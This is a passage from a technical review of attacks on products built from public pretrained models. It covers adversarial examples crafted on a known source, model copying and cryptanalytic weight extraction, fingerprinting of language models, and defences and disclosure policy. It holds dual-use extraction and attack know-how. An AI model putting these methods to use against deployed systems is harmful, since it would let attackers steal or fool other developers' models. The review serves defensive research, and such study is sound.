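| Full TransferBreaker | 16% | 24% | 43% |

A simpler version of the defence protected best against an attacker who has only the source. The full version does about three points worse against that attacker but 13 points better against the imitator. Even so, an error rate of 43% makes a transcript close to useless, and the advantage over ordinary adversarial training is only two points. The researchers trained each model once because repeating the training would have cost too much, so this gap could be due to chance.

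They also measured how the damage to defended models grows with the attacker's knowledge, using two models in the same two languages.

| What the attacker has | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17% |
| The public source | 26% |
| The source, the defence method and other recordings | 45% |
| The source, the defence method and the developer's own recordings | 49% |
| The private model's weights | 58% |

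Most of the increase comes from knowing the defence method, which Nafez and colleagues have published. Also having the developer's recordings adds only four points, so keeping the training data secret protects the model much less than one might expect.

The figures for attacks from the source seem fairly reliable, because seven other attack methods raised the error rate by less than four points in every case. However, the researchers tested only attacks meant to spoil the transcript, not ones meant to produce a sentence of the attacker's choice. They also added the noise directly to the audio files instead of playing it through a loudspeaker, which could weaken it.

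Training with the defence takes about 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and nearly twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, but the finished model runs as fast as before. With less than three hours of original training recordings for each language, the defence also reduced the error rate under attack from about 95% to 26% for Finnish and 35% for Vietnamese.

### Robust sources and their descendants

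In TransferBreaker, the developer starts from an ordinary public model and adds the defence during fine-tuning. It would be less work if someone trained the public model to be robust, meaning that it usually answers correctly even when an attacker has altered the input, and every model built on it inherited that robustness.

A model built on a copied feature extractor can inherit its strengths for the same reason it inherits its weaknesses. If small changes to a picture hardly affect the copied features, they also hardly affect the answer, unless the new final layers greatly amplify the differences.

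Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested whether image classifiers stay robust after retraining. They took adversarially trained networks and retrained them on ordinary pictures, starting with only the last layer and then including progressively more layers. Robustness did not drop when they retrained only the final layers, but it fell suddenly as they retrained more.

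They then transferred a robust network from CIFAR-100 to a new task, CIFAR-10. They either froze the copied layers or retrained the whole network with a penalty for moving its features away from the source network's. The stronger the penalty, the less the features change.

| How the new classifier was made | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on adversarial pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source, frozen | 83.1% | 0% |
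| Robust source, frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| Robust source, retrained with a strong penalty | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Robust source, retrained with a medium penalty | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| Robust source, retrained with a weak penalty | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| Robust source, retrained with almost no penalty | 89.1% | 0.6% |

With almost no penalty, the retrained classifier was the most accurate of all on ordinary pictures but lost nearly all its robustness, even though it started from a robust network. A medium penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy without losing robustness. This penalty resembles the last term of TransferBreaker's objective, which also ties the new model's features to the source's. But Shafahi and colleagues' source was already robust, so they could train on ordinary pictures alone.

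The robust classifiers still got more than four in five adversarial pictures wrong. These were made using each new classifier's own weights, the hardest kind of attack to resist, and even the source model got only 22.8% of such pictures right on its original task. An attacker with only the public model would probably cause fewer errors, as in the speech experiments, but Shafahi and colleagues did not test this.

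Robustness also carried over better between similar tasks. A robust network trained on half of CIFAR-100's categories classified 25.2% of adversarial images correctly when reused for the same half, and 15.9% when reused for the other half.

A robust source usually does worse on its own task, which might put developers off, but it can be a better starting point for other tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet models as sources for 12 image tasks. With frozen layers, the robust sources gave 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 81.3% for ordinary sources, and 81.2% against 60.1% on CIFAR-100. With the whole network retrained, the robust sources were about as good or slightly better.

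This seems to contradict Shafahi and colleagues, whose robust sources gave lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. But they mostly used one level of robustness, while Salman and colleagues trained sources at several levels and chose the best one for each task. For 10 of the 12 tasks, the best sources had trained against much smaller changes than the best ones for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These comparisons give developers a reason to choose a robust source, but they measured accuracy on ordinary pictures, not how much robustness the new models keep. A source chosen for accuracy may also have little robustness to pass on.

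### When robustness survives fine-tuning

Later research also suggests that fine-tuning often destroys robustness. *BIRD* (2025), which proposes a way to transfer robustness from a small model to a larger one, attributes the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability as it learns a new one. Methods that keep the new features close to the source model's can prevent this, but according to *BIRD* they work only if the robust features suit the new task, which requires a source model trained on a large and varied dataset. Shafahi and colleagues' results for similar and dissimilar halves of CIFAR-100 are consistent with this.

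Most public models have not been adversarially trained, so Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, studied how robustness changes when an ordinary one is fine-tuned. They built 231 classifiers from one vision transformer, using seven fine-tuning methods, and tested them repeatedly during training. On a dataset of everyday objects in 256 categories, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10%.

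Li and colleagues suggest that a model first adapts its inherited general features, then gains its last few points of accuracy from subtle patterns in the new data, which an attacker can easily disturb. Robustness fell more steeply for harder tasks, such as telling 200 species of bird apart, than for CIFAR-10, whose categories the source model had already learned. A developer could keep more robustness by stopping fine-tuning early, but would lose some accuracy.

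The fine-tuning method also mattered. Retraining every layer and training only the final one both gave poor compromises between accuracy and robustness, while methods that change a small number of weights throughout the network did better. Freezing worked for Shafahi and colleagues because their source model was robust, but an ordinary source model has little robustness to preserve. The percentages in the two studies are not comparable, because Li and colleagues' changes to the images were only an eighth as large as those in the CIFAR experiments above.

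A developer whose source model is not robust can add adversarial training during fine-tuning, as TransferBreaker does. However, *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that this often gives much worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, even with small changes to the input, and sometimes leaves a classifier little better than guessing. The model takes much longer to start learning the new task, so a developer who stops at the usual time may conclude that the source was useless. The paper proposes varying the size of the changes on a schedule during training.

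Starting from a robust source does not guarantee the best result either. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 combinations of pretrained model, dataset and training method, all fine-tuned for robustness. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, despite the growing popularity of robust sources and transformers. If the developer uses adversarial training, the quality of the source model's features may matter more than its robustness.

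Fine-tuning for robustness usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and has to be repeated for every task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* cites an earlier method that raised accuracy on adversarial pictures from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered it on ordinary pictures from 82.0% to 68.7%. The paper's own defence, ZePAD, combines three networks. Two come from different public sources and go through adversarial training, and the developer trains the third on ordinary pictures from the new task. Networks tend to be more confident about inputs like those they trained on, so ZePAD uses their confidence to decide which to rely on.

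Despite the title, the defence requires some sacrifice. With sources pretrained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on ordinary pictures was almost unchanged for two tasks, but for individual sources it fell by as much as 3.8 points. On other tasks average accuracy rose sharply, from 66.4% to 94.6% for photographs of house numbers. Much of that gain probably comes from the third network, which learned the task directly, rather than from the defence against attacks. The developer also has to run three networks instead of one.

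Leaving the weights unchanged may avoid forgetting altogether. Large transformers can learn a task from examples in their input, without any fine-tuning, which researchers call in-context learning. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a deep enough model needs only one round of adversarial pretraining. Given unaltered examples of a task absent from its pretraining, the model approaches the lowest error that any classifier could achieve under attack. A model with standard pretraining does not approach that error, even with unlimited data.

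The proof covers a simplified transformer and a single family of tasks, separating bell-shaped clusters of points. Even in this setting, adversarial pretraining can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, and unlimited data does not prevent the drop.

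## Copying a model once its source is known

Knowing the source model also helps someone who wants to copy a product rather than fool it, because they only have to work out what the developer added or changed.

How much work that leaves depends on which layers the developer retrained. Suppose a developer builds a classifier with 20 categories from a public network whose layers form five blocks:

| Part of the classifier | Weights |
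|---|---|
| Block 1 | 10,000 |
| Block 2 | 90,000 |
| Block 3 | 400,000 |
| Block 4 | 1,500,000 |
| Block 5 | 3,000,000 |
| New final layer | 20,020 |

The final layer turns 1,000 features into 20 scores, and each score needs 1,000 weights and a constant. If the developer trained only this layer, the copier has 99.6% of the 5,020,020 weights. If the developer also retrained block 5, the copier has 39.8%, even though four of the six parts are unchanged. If the developer retrained every block, the copier may not have any exact weights, but if the fine-tuning was light, the public weights are still a much better starting point than random numbers.

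### What counts as a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish between copies by what they match. Two of their measures are

accuracy = share of inputs that the copy labels correctly

fidelity = share of inputs that the copy labels as the original does

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly. One copy labels the same 90 correctly, along with five that the original got wrong, and gives the last five wrong labels that differ from the original's. Its accuracy is 95% and its fidelity is 90%. A second copy gives the original's answer for 98 pictures, including eight of its ten mistakes, and gives different wrong labels for the other two. Its accuracy is 90% and its fidelity is 98%.

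A competitor who wants a working product would prefer a copy that is accurate on the task. An attacker would prefer one that closely matches the original's predictions, because adversarial examples made on it are more likely to fool the original.

A stricter goal is functional equivalence, which means that the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Even then, the weights can differ. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. For any input x, 3 × ReLU(2x) equals 6 × ReLU(x), so weights of 2 and 3 give the same outputs as weights of 1 and 6. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. Outputs alone therefore can't determine the exact weights of such a network. But a copier who has identified the source can get the exact weights of the frozen layers from the public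 file.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that making a functionally equivalent copy can be impractical. They construct small networks that output zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so a copier may have to search nearly the whole input space to find the exceptions. For images with 256 brightness levels, such a network only 30 units wide can require around 10^24 queries. They designed these networks to be hard to copy, and ordinary ones may be much easier.

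### Training a copy on a model's answers

The usual way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. The copier doesn't need to know the original's source, architecture or training data. Jagielski and colleagues used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to attack a classifier trained on a billion private images.

Companies can do the same with language models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can fine-tune a model on a stronger model's outputs and reproduce its abilities for a fraction of the original training cost. The copy may still be worse than the original. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a survey of these attacks, early attempts to imitate ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models reproduced its style but were much less accurate about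 facts. Copying is easier when the copier wants only part of what a model does. In one experiment on image classifiers described in the survey, copies that covered only a few classes did better than copies that covered all of them, for the same number of queries.

Chen and colleagues tested whether this kind of copying works better after their fingerprinting method has identified the source. They built four CIFAR-10 classifiers on AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG16 and VGG19. They then trained copies of each classifier starting from each of the four public models, plus one with the right architecture but random starting weights. To train the copies, they sent the classifier images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, and received only the top label for each image.

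With at least 10,000 queries, the copies that started from the right source had higher accuracy and fidelity than the others. Starting from the right source often worked well even when the copier guessed the new final layers wrong. Chen and colleagues present the results as graphs and call the gain over the copy with random starting weights "obviously higher", but don't give its size.

The experiment favoured the copier in two ways. Chen and colleagues froze the copied layers by default, so the right source probably contained nearly all of each classifier's weights. The CIFAR-100 pictures also suited the task. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers easier to copy, reports that attacks work better when the copier's pictures are more complex than the original training data. It also reports that a copy trained from scratch does better when the original classifier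 was trained from scratch than when it was built on a pretrained model. This fits Chen and colleagues' result, since in both studies the copy did better when it started in the same way as the original.

Identifying the source took only 700 queries, while the advantage it gave in copying was clear only from 10,000.

### Models partly hidden in secure hardware

When a model runs on a phone, the simplest way to copy it is to take the file. The app surveys found many identical model files in different apps, but these could have come from a shared supplier. A company may also have permission to use another's model, as the Cursor case showed.

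A developer can prevent this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the phone's owner can't read. But this can make the model 50 times slower, so several research groups have proposed hiding only the most sensitive part and running the rest on the phone's faster graphics chip, where the owner can read it. They assumed that the exposed part would reveal little.

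Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five of these schemes against a copier who has the public source model. The copier starts with the public model, replaces its weights with any private ones the scheme exposes, and then trains the result on the product's answers. Those answers contain only labels, and the copier is limited to fewer queries than 1% of the number of training pictures (under 500 for CIFAR-100).

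The researchers tried this on all 12 combinations of three networks and four image datasets. The table gives the results for a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100.

| Scheme | What it hides | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | 79.3% |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU layers, and it scrambles the rest | 78.5% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% |
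| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights, and the ReLU layers | 74.8% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% |
| Full protection | Everything | 15.4% |

Over the 12 cases, copies of the partly hidden models were on average 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as copies of fully hidden ones. The figure for copies of unprotected models was 4.28, so the schemes gave little protection. With only the last layer of the ResNet18 classifier hidden, the copier could also tell correctly 81% of the time whether a picture had been in the training data, compared with 50% by guessing.

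These multiples measure the value of the exposed private weights, not of knowing the source, because the copier facing full protection also knew the source. The developer's training had changed every layer of these classifiers, so the exposed weights contained much of what the classifier had learned from private data. With the public source and a few hundred labels but no private weights, the copier reached only 15.4%. Identifying the source is therefore not enough to copy a fully retrained model when the service allows few queries.

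The public model helped the copier fill in the hidden parts. It also let Zhang and colleagues undo ShadowNet's scrambling and recover 95% of the scrambled weights, probably because the private weights were still close enough to the public ones to match them up. The DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers reported that their schemes worked, but tested them against copiers without a public model. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat their main test without the public model, so their results don't show how much of the copies' accuracy depends on it.

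It is hard to predict how much of a model must be hidden to protect it from copying. For AlexNet, the researchers hid layers from the end backwards until a copy was no better than one made with the whole model hidden. They had to hide the whole network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39% of the computation for the other two image datasets.

### Recovering the exact weights

Some researchers try to calculate a model's weights from its answers instead of training a copy. Since 2020, cryptographers have treated this as a form of codebreaking. Their attacks look for the bend in the output where a ReLU switches on. For example, the output of 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) is zero until x reaches 2, then rises with a slope of 6. From the position of the bend and the change in slope, an attacker can calculate the unit's weights, apart from a scaling that no query can determine. In a larger network, the attacker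 uses many such bends to work out the first layer, then uses that layer to work out the next.

According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), almost all earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number of layers and the size of each. Identification matters for this research partly because anyone who has identified a public source also knows its architecture.

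Shen and colleagues showed that an attacker does not always need to know the architecture. They guess the size of a layer, begin recovering the weights, and check for patterns that appear only when the guess is right. They recovered every architecture they tried. The largest network had 55,050 weights and classified handwritten digits. Recovering it took about 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes. Knowing the architecture saves little time for such small networks. With the faster of their two methods, another network took 40 seconds to recover when the architecture was known and 59 seconds when it was not.

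Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did the same for small convolutional networks. Each unit's recovered weights are zero outside the small square of the image that its filter covers. The size of these squares gives the filter size, and the distance between them gives how far the filter moves at each step. The method works even if the service returns only labels. Recovering one network with two convolutional layers took about 1.5 million queries, and finding its architecture took no extra queries.

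Work on transformers still assumes the architecture is known. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) describes an attack that recovered a complete transformer layer with up to 1,049,088 weights. At that size, the attack needed about one query for every two to four weights. The recovered layer's outputs differed from the original's by less than one part in 10^14 when the original used 64-bit numbers, and by at most 0.8% when it used 16-bit numbers.

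These conditions are very different from those of a commercial chatbot. The attacker fed arbitrary lists of numbers directly into the layer and read the numbers that came out, whereas a chatbot's users send and receive text. The layer had artificial weights and was not part of a larger model, and even Llama 3.2 1B has about a thousand times as many weights. Zheng and colleagues mention a November 2026 attack on several layers at once, but it worked only on small artificial models and required much more precise arithmetic and more of the model's output.

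If a developer froze the copied layers, identifying the source can therefore reveal more weights exactly than any of these attacks, over two million for MobileNet V2. If the developer added only one final layer, its weights may also be easy to find. Once they have the earlier layers, Shen and colleagues recover the last one by solving a set of linear equations, in a time that rounds to zero seconds. This method requires the exact scores, but many services return only a label.

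## Protecting the model and deciding what to disclose

A developer can make the source model harder to identify or make identifying it less useful to an attacker. Encrypting the model file does only the first. Training the model to withstand changes made on its source, as TransferBreaker does, is meant to do the second. Very few measures do both, and some that help with one may hurt the other.

### Protecting the model file

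Developers have often shipped models with no protection. In a 2021 study of Android apps, Huang and colleagues cited an earlier count in which the owners of only 47 of 120 popular AI apps (39.2%) had tried to protect their models. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, by Sun, Sun and colleagues, was the first empirical study of model protection on phones. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, the study found that 41% of machine-learning apps had no protection and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the rest. If both figures are shares of apps, an attacker could extract the model from about 80% of the apps.

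A more recent count found even less protection. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes a watermark for models already inside apps, searched 63,121 Android apps and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models. Those apps held 1,345 readable models and 21 encrypted ones, so 1.5% of the models were encrypted. The true share is probably higher, because the search relied on TensorFlow Lite's keywords and usual file names, and a developer who encrypts a model may also rename it.

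Encryption has a basic weakness on a device the attacker controls, because the app must decrypt the model before running it, which temporarily leaves a readable copy in memory. *THEMIS* tested its tool on five real apps, two of which had encrypted models. Extraction took about a minute for each of those two and 20 to 31 seconds for the others.

Obfuscation is meant to avoid this by never reassembling the original weights. One common technique is to scale the weights in one layer and cancel the scaling later. Suppose a layer computes 4x + 2 and the next computes 5y + 1. For x = 3, the first gives 14 and the second gives 71. The developer can halve the first layer's numbers, to 2x + 1, and double the next layer's weight, to 10y + 1. The first layer now gives 7, and the second still gives 71. Neither weight in the file matches the public model, so a search for equal weights finds nothing.

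In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a key to this idea. Their scheme splits the number that cancels the scaling into two factors, one stored in the model and one that comes from the user's key, so someone who steals the file without a key gets wrong answers. The scheme also disguises the layers' names and arrangement. It relies on authorised users not sharing their keys, and the researchers do not assume that the credential check is impossible to bypass.

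In their 2026 survey of AI on phones, Huang and colleagues collected measurements for several such defences:

| Defence | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator: renames, adds and disguises layers | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% slower, 20% more memory, 3.2 to 59.8 MB added to the app |
| DynaMO: scales weights in linked layers | Share of weights extracted falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
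| MMGuard: ties the model to one app | A stolen or altered model stops working | Start-up takes 50% to 69% longer; worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| NNSplitter: keeps 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware | Accuracy without the hidden weights falls to 10% | Needs secure hardware |
| TZ-LLM: runs a whole language model in secure hardware | Protects the weights even if an attacker controls the phone's operating system | First token 5.2% to 28.3% later, the rest 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

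A structural similarity of 0.67 is below the 0.8 that the app surveys counted as a close match, so if the two measures are the same, ModelObfuscator would hide a source from those surveys. DynaMO still leaves about half the weights exposed, and a much smaller share can be enough to identify a source. The amount of time and memory it adds is also disputed, since *DynaMO* (2024) calls the increase negligible.

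The survey describes a limit shared by all the obfuscation methods. The disguised model must still give the original's answers, so the disguised pieces have to come together somewhere while it runs, and an attacker can look there. MMGuard has a similar problem, because the code that checks the key is also on the attacker's phone.

Secure hardware is stronger, but hiding only part of a network in it has worked badly against copiers who have the public source model. TEESlice, another scheme in the survey, lets anyone see which public model the product uses and hides only what the developer added. It starts with the public model and trains the private additions as small, separate slices. The slices stay in the secure hardware, while most of the public model's arithmetic runs on the faster graphics chip. According to Song and colleagues, this design resists the attack that broke the earlier schemes.

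Encrypted computation runs the model without decrypting its weights and needs no secure hardware. But Song and colleagues point out that it can be several orders of magnitude slower than normal computation and still leaves the network's structure exposed. It would protect the weights of a product built on MobileNet but would not hide that the product uses MobileNet's design.

### Limiting what the answers reveal

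A service can return only its top label and withhold the scores. This blocks fingerprinting methods that need the scores, but not Chen and colleagues' test, which only checks whether two pictures get the same label, something any commercially useful classifier has to reveal.

Limiting queries helps more, but the limit has to be very low. Chen and colleagues' test rarely picked the wrong source even with 140 pictures, and few services could limit customers to fewer than that. A limit mainly hinders investigators who have hundreds of candidates to test, or who want to go on to copy the model, which takes far more queries.

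The service can also alter each picture before classifying it. The artificial pictures in the fingerprinting pairs depend on a precise pattern of pixels, while ordinary photographs can still be classified after small changes. When Chen and colleagues had their classifiers crop each picture at random to 85% of its area and stretch it back to full size, the test identified 13 of 21 sources instead of all 21. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 77.5% to 72.3%. That is a large loss for a defence that still fails more often than not, though Chen and colleagues describe it as effective.

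For language models, the equivalent is to change the wording of the answers. In *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) had a second language model rewrite each answer before the user saw it. They tested this against LLMmap, a tool that identifies models from their replies to a few chosen questions. Rewriting the answers reduced LLMmap's success rate from at least 90% for each of nine open models to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model.

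The result also depended on the second model's instructions. Across seven sets, LLMmap identified the true model between 24.4% and 47.4% of the time, and it sometimes identified the rewriting model instead. The rewritten answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.944. That score may barely change when a figure is altered or a "not" is dropped, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the answers were still correct. The service also has to run two models for every reply.

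Rewriting a model's answers hides its style much better than its knowledge. A filter that preserves meaning also preserves the model's mistakes, so it should offer little protection against tests based on shared wrong answers. Kurian and colleagues tried only one tool and did not train it on rewritten answers.

Someone who can't read a chatbot's replies may still get clues about which model it uses from the network traffic. A chatbot usually sends its reply in pieces, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports identifying language models from encrypted traffic alone, with 98.5% accuracy among five candidates and 92.2% among twenty. These tests involved recognising known models, not tracing a modified model to its source.

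The study then tried two low-overhead defences. Accuracy without them was 93.2%. Rewriting the user's prompts without changing their meaning lowered it to 69.5%. Varying the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Guessing would have given 10%. Padding the packets, sending replies in batches or adding dummy traffic should hide more, but would use bandwidth or make the chatbot slower, and the study did not measure them. It concludes that a defence has to change the whole pattern of the traffic, because hiding one feature, such as packet size, leaves the others visible.

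### Hiding the physical traces

Mohammadi and colleagues list countermeasures for each kind of hardware trace, nearly all of which reduce speed, use more power or take up more chip area. The survey describes these effects only in general terms, such as "moderate slowdown", so a developer can't use it to work out how much they would affect a particular product.

Some of these measures protect the weights but not the architecture. Masking combines each sensitive number with a random one before the arithmetic and removes the random part afterwards, which breaks the link between the weights and the power the chip draws. But the chip still does about the same amount of work in each layer, so the long burst of a convolution should remain visible in the power trace. Running the operations within a layer in random order makes it hard to line up traces, which an attacker must do to recover the weights,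 but it may leave the length of each layer unchanged. A developer who wants to hide which public design they used needs measures that change the overall shape of the trace.

Dummy operations obscure the model's activity with meaningless work and memory accesses, but they greatly increase computing time. Balanced logic, a chip design in which every operation switches the same number of bits, evens out power use but needs a larger and slower chip. Adding electrical noise is simple but uses more power. Metal shielding blocks radio emissions and adds almost no delay, but it makes the device larger and more expensive. It is common in military equipment but less likely in a cheap camera.

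An operator can defend against a program that shares the processor's cache by giving each customer a separate part of the cache, or by repeatedly changing which memory addresses map to which part. Separating the cache uses memory and slows shared machines, while changing the mapping causes a moderate slowdown. Operators can also watch for the attack, since repeated probing causes unusual numbers of cache misses that a classifier can learn to recognise. Most research on this kind of detection concerns programs that protect encryption keys. Mohammadi and colleagues expect it to work for neural networks too, but this has not yet been shown.

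### Changing the model itself

Identification and source-based attacks both depend on the deployed layers behaving like the public ones. Huang and colleagues therefore advised developers in 2021 to change the structure and weights of a public model as much as possible, especially a common one such as MobileNet.

That advice is based on their attacks on only ten apps. The obvious way to follow it is to retrain more layers, which usually helps, but the skin cancer app and the speech models remained easy to attack even after extensive retraining.

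A developer can instead push the model away from its source on purpose. Wang and colleagues proposed this in 2018, and Chen and colleagues tested a version of it that trains every layer to minimise

classification error − λ × distance between the new features and the source's

where λ is a very small number (10⁻⁶) that keeps the second term from taking over. The model is rewarded for classifying correctly while using different features from the source. With this training, the fingerprinting test identified only 7 of 21 sources, compared with the three expected from guessing among seven candidates. An investigator can try to get round the defence with pairs made from earlier layers, which training usually changes less, but the test then identified only five.

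The protected classifiers averaged 79.1% accuracy on ordinary pictures, slightly above the 77.5% of the unprotected ones, perhaps because training all the layers also adapted them to the task. But the developer has to train the whole network, which is part of the work that a pretrained model is meant to save. The classifiers all did the same ten-class task, and a classifier with little training data might do worse.

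The same training should make source-based adversarial examples less effective, since a change that disturbs the public model's features need not disturb the new ones. Chen and colleagues measured only identification, so they did not test this. Part of TransferBreaker's training instead ties the new model's internal representations to the source's. That reduced the harm from attacks crafted using the source, but it may also leave the source easier to recognise, which Nafez and colleagues did not test. A developer choosing between the two methods has to decide whether having the source identified or being attacked is the greater worry.

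| Measure | Does it hide the source? | Does it reduce harm once the source is known? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting or obfuscating the file | Partly | Protects the developer's own weights for a time, but not against altered inputs |
| Keeping only the private additions in secure hardware | No | Makes copying harder |
| Returning only labels | Not reliably | Makes copying slower |
| Rewording a language model's answers | Partly | Little |
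| Shielding and dummy operations | Yes, from physical traces | Protects weights that an attacker still has to measure |
| Training the features away from the source's | Largely, in one experiment | Probably, but Chen and colleagues did not test it |
| Training against changes made on the source | Probably not | Yes, in the speech experiments |

### The case for keeping the source secret

Kurian and colleagues argue that identifying the model behind a service compromises its users' privacy, helps competitors analyse it and makes it easier to attack the model's known weaknesses. In 2021, Huang and colleagues cited a shopping app whose model had a file name beginning "mobilenet", which gave an attacker a starting point. Knowing the source model had helped their own attacks, so they called for measures to keep such information private.

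Keeping the source model secret also helps even if an attacker can eventually identify it, because the attacker must send queries to do so and the operator may notice them. Kurian and colleagues point out that a fingerprinting method needing fewer queries is less likely to be detected. If the operator publishes the model's name, the attacker needs no queries to identify it and can prepare everything in private, so the operator loses that warning.

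Publishing the name also gives competitors the benefit of the developer's search for a good source.

### The case for disclosing it

Customers and attackers both want to know which public model a product is built on, because the product may share that model's vulnerabilities. If researchers find a backdoor in a public model, every company using a product built on it needs to know quickly. Chen and colleagues describe an urgent need for ways to detect such vulnerable sources, and offer their fingerprinting test as one. But the test often fails to distinguish a backdoored model from its clean original, so a customer who relied on it could easily miss the problem. If the product's documentation named the model, customers could check immediately.

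Licence holders and copyright auditors have a similar interest in disclosure. Without it, they depend on fingerprinting. Shao and colleagues recommend this method to them, but it sometimes leads to accusations against the wrong company. Disclosure also benefits honest developers by removing doubt about which model they used.

Secrecy also often fails, as it did for Cursor and Rakuten, which then had to explain both where their models came from and why they hadn't disclosed it. An attacker targeting an image app hardly needs a leak, because MobileNet would often be the right guess.

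The oldest argument comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has the whole system except the key. By the same reasoning, developers should test their products against attackers who know which public model the product was built on, as Nafez and colleagues did. The analogy is imperfect because a cipher's key is short, random and easy to replace. The nearest thing to a key in a fine-tuned model is the difference between its weights and the public ones, which may be small and can't be changed without more training.

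This makes Kerckhoffs's rule more useful for deciding how to test a product than for deciding what to publish. A product that is safe only while its source model is secret is not safe, but that doesn't mean the developer should publish the model's name. Publishing it does the least harm when the model is easy to guess, and the most when the model is unusual and the developer has changed it little. In either case, the developer can tell a customer, an auditor or a regulator in confidence. The strongest arguments for disclosure concern these people, and telling them privately need not reveal the name to anonymous attackers, who are the main reason for secrecy.

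Companies also differ over what counts as a leak. Agyemang and colleagues found internal build labels in all 166 Apple models they checked that use Apple's newer program format. They reported the labels to Apple, along with exposed internal storage paths and a crash. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none crossed a security boundary. These labels show where a file came from inside Apple, not which public model it derives from, but the decision suggests that a large vendor may not treat information about a model's origin as a vulnerability.

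### What official and industry documents ask for

In 2025, MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, listed discovering a model's family as an attack technique, because the knowledge helps an attacker choose and tailor an attack. Its recommended defences included limiting what an organisation publishes about the AI technology in its products and keeping an AI bill of materials, a full inventory of the models, data and software that went into a system. The inventory helps the organisation respond quickly when somebody finds a flaw in one of these components. An organisation can do both if it shares the inventory only with those who need it.

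CycloneDX, a widely used format for software inventories, has covered machine-learning models since 2023. It has a field for listing the components that another component is derived from, so a supplier can name a source model in a form that a customer's software can search. The format does not require anyone to fill in that field or publish the inventory.

The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, the NIST terminology report, is cautious about defences that depend on keeping information from attackers. It mentions limiting queries, detecting suspicious ones and hardening systems against side channels as ways to hinder model extraction, but warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get round them. The report is a guide to attacks and defences and sets no rule on what to disclose.

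The EU has gone furthest in requiring disclosure, though mostly not to the public. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. Both must cover the model's architecture, number of weights and licence. The public gets a summary of the training data. The Act protects trade secrets. It also exempts openly licensed models from both requirements if their weights and architecture are public, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

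The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, deals more directly with a model's origin. Its documentation form includes a field for any earlier general-purpose model from which the provider's model derives. A company that only adapts another company's model may not count as a provider. Under Commission guidelines from the same month, it usually becomes one if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Light fine-tuning of a language model would fall far below that threshold. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing as the base model's, so a model like Composer 2 would be well above the threshold if offered in the EU.

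These rules also don't apply to most of the products in the app surveys, because a classifier for flowers or banknotes is not a general-purpose model. The Act separately requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk, which include some medical and safety uses, to document any third-party pretrained systems they used and how they modified them. That documentation goes to the authorities, so a customer who wants to know the source would still have to ask.
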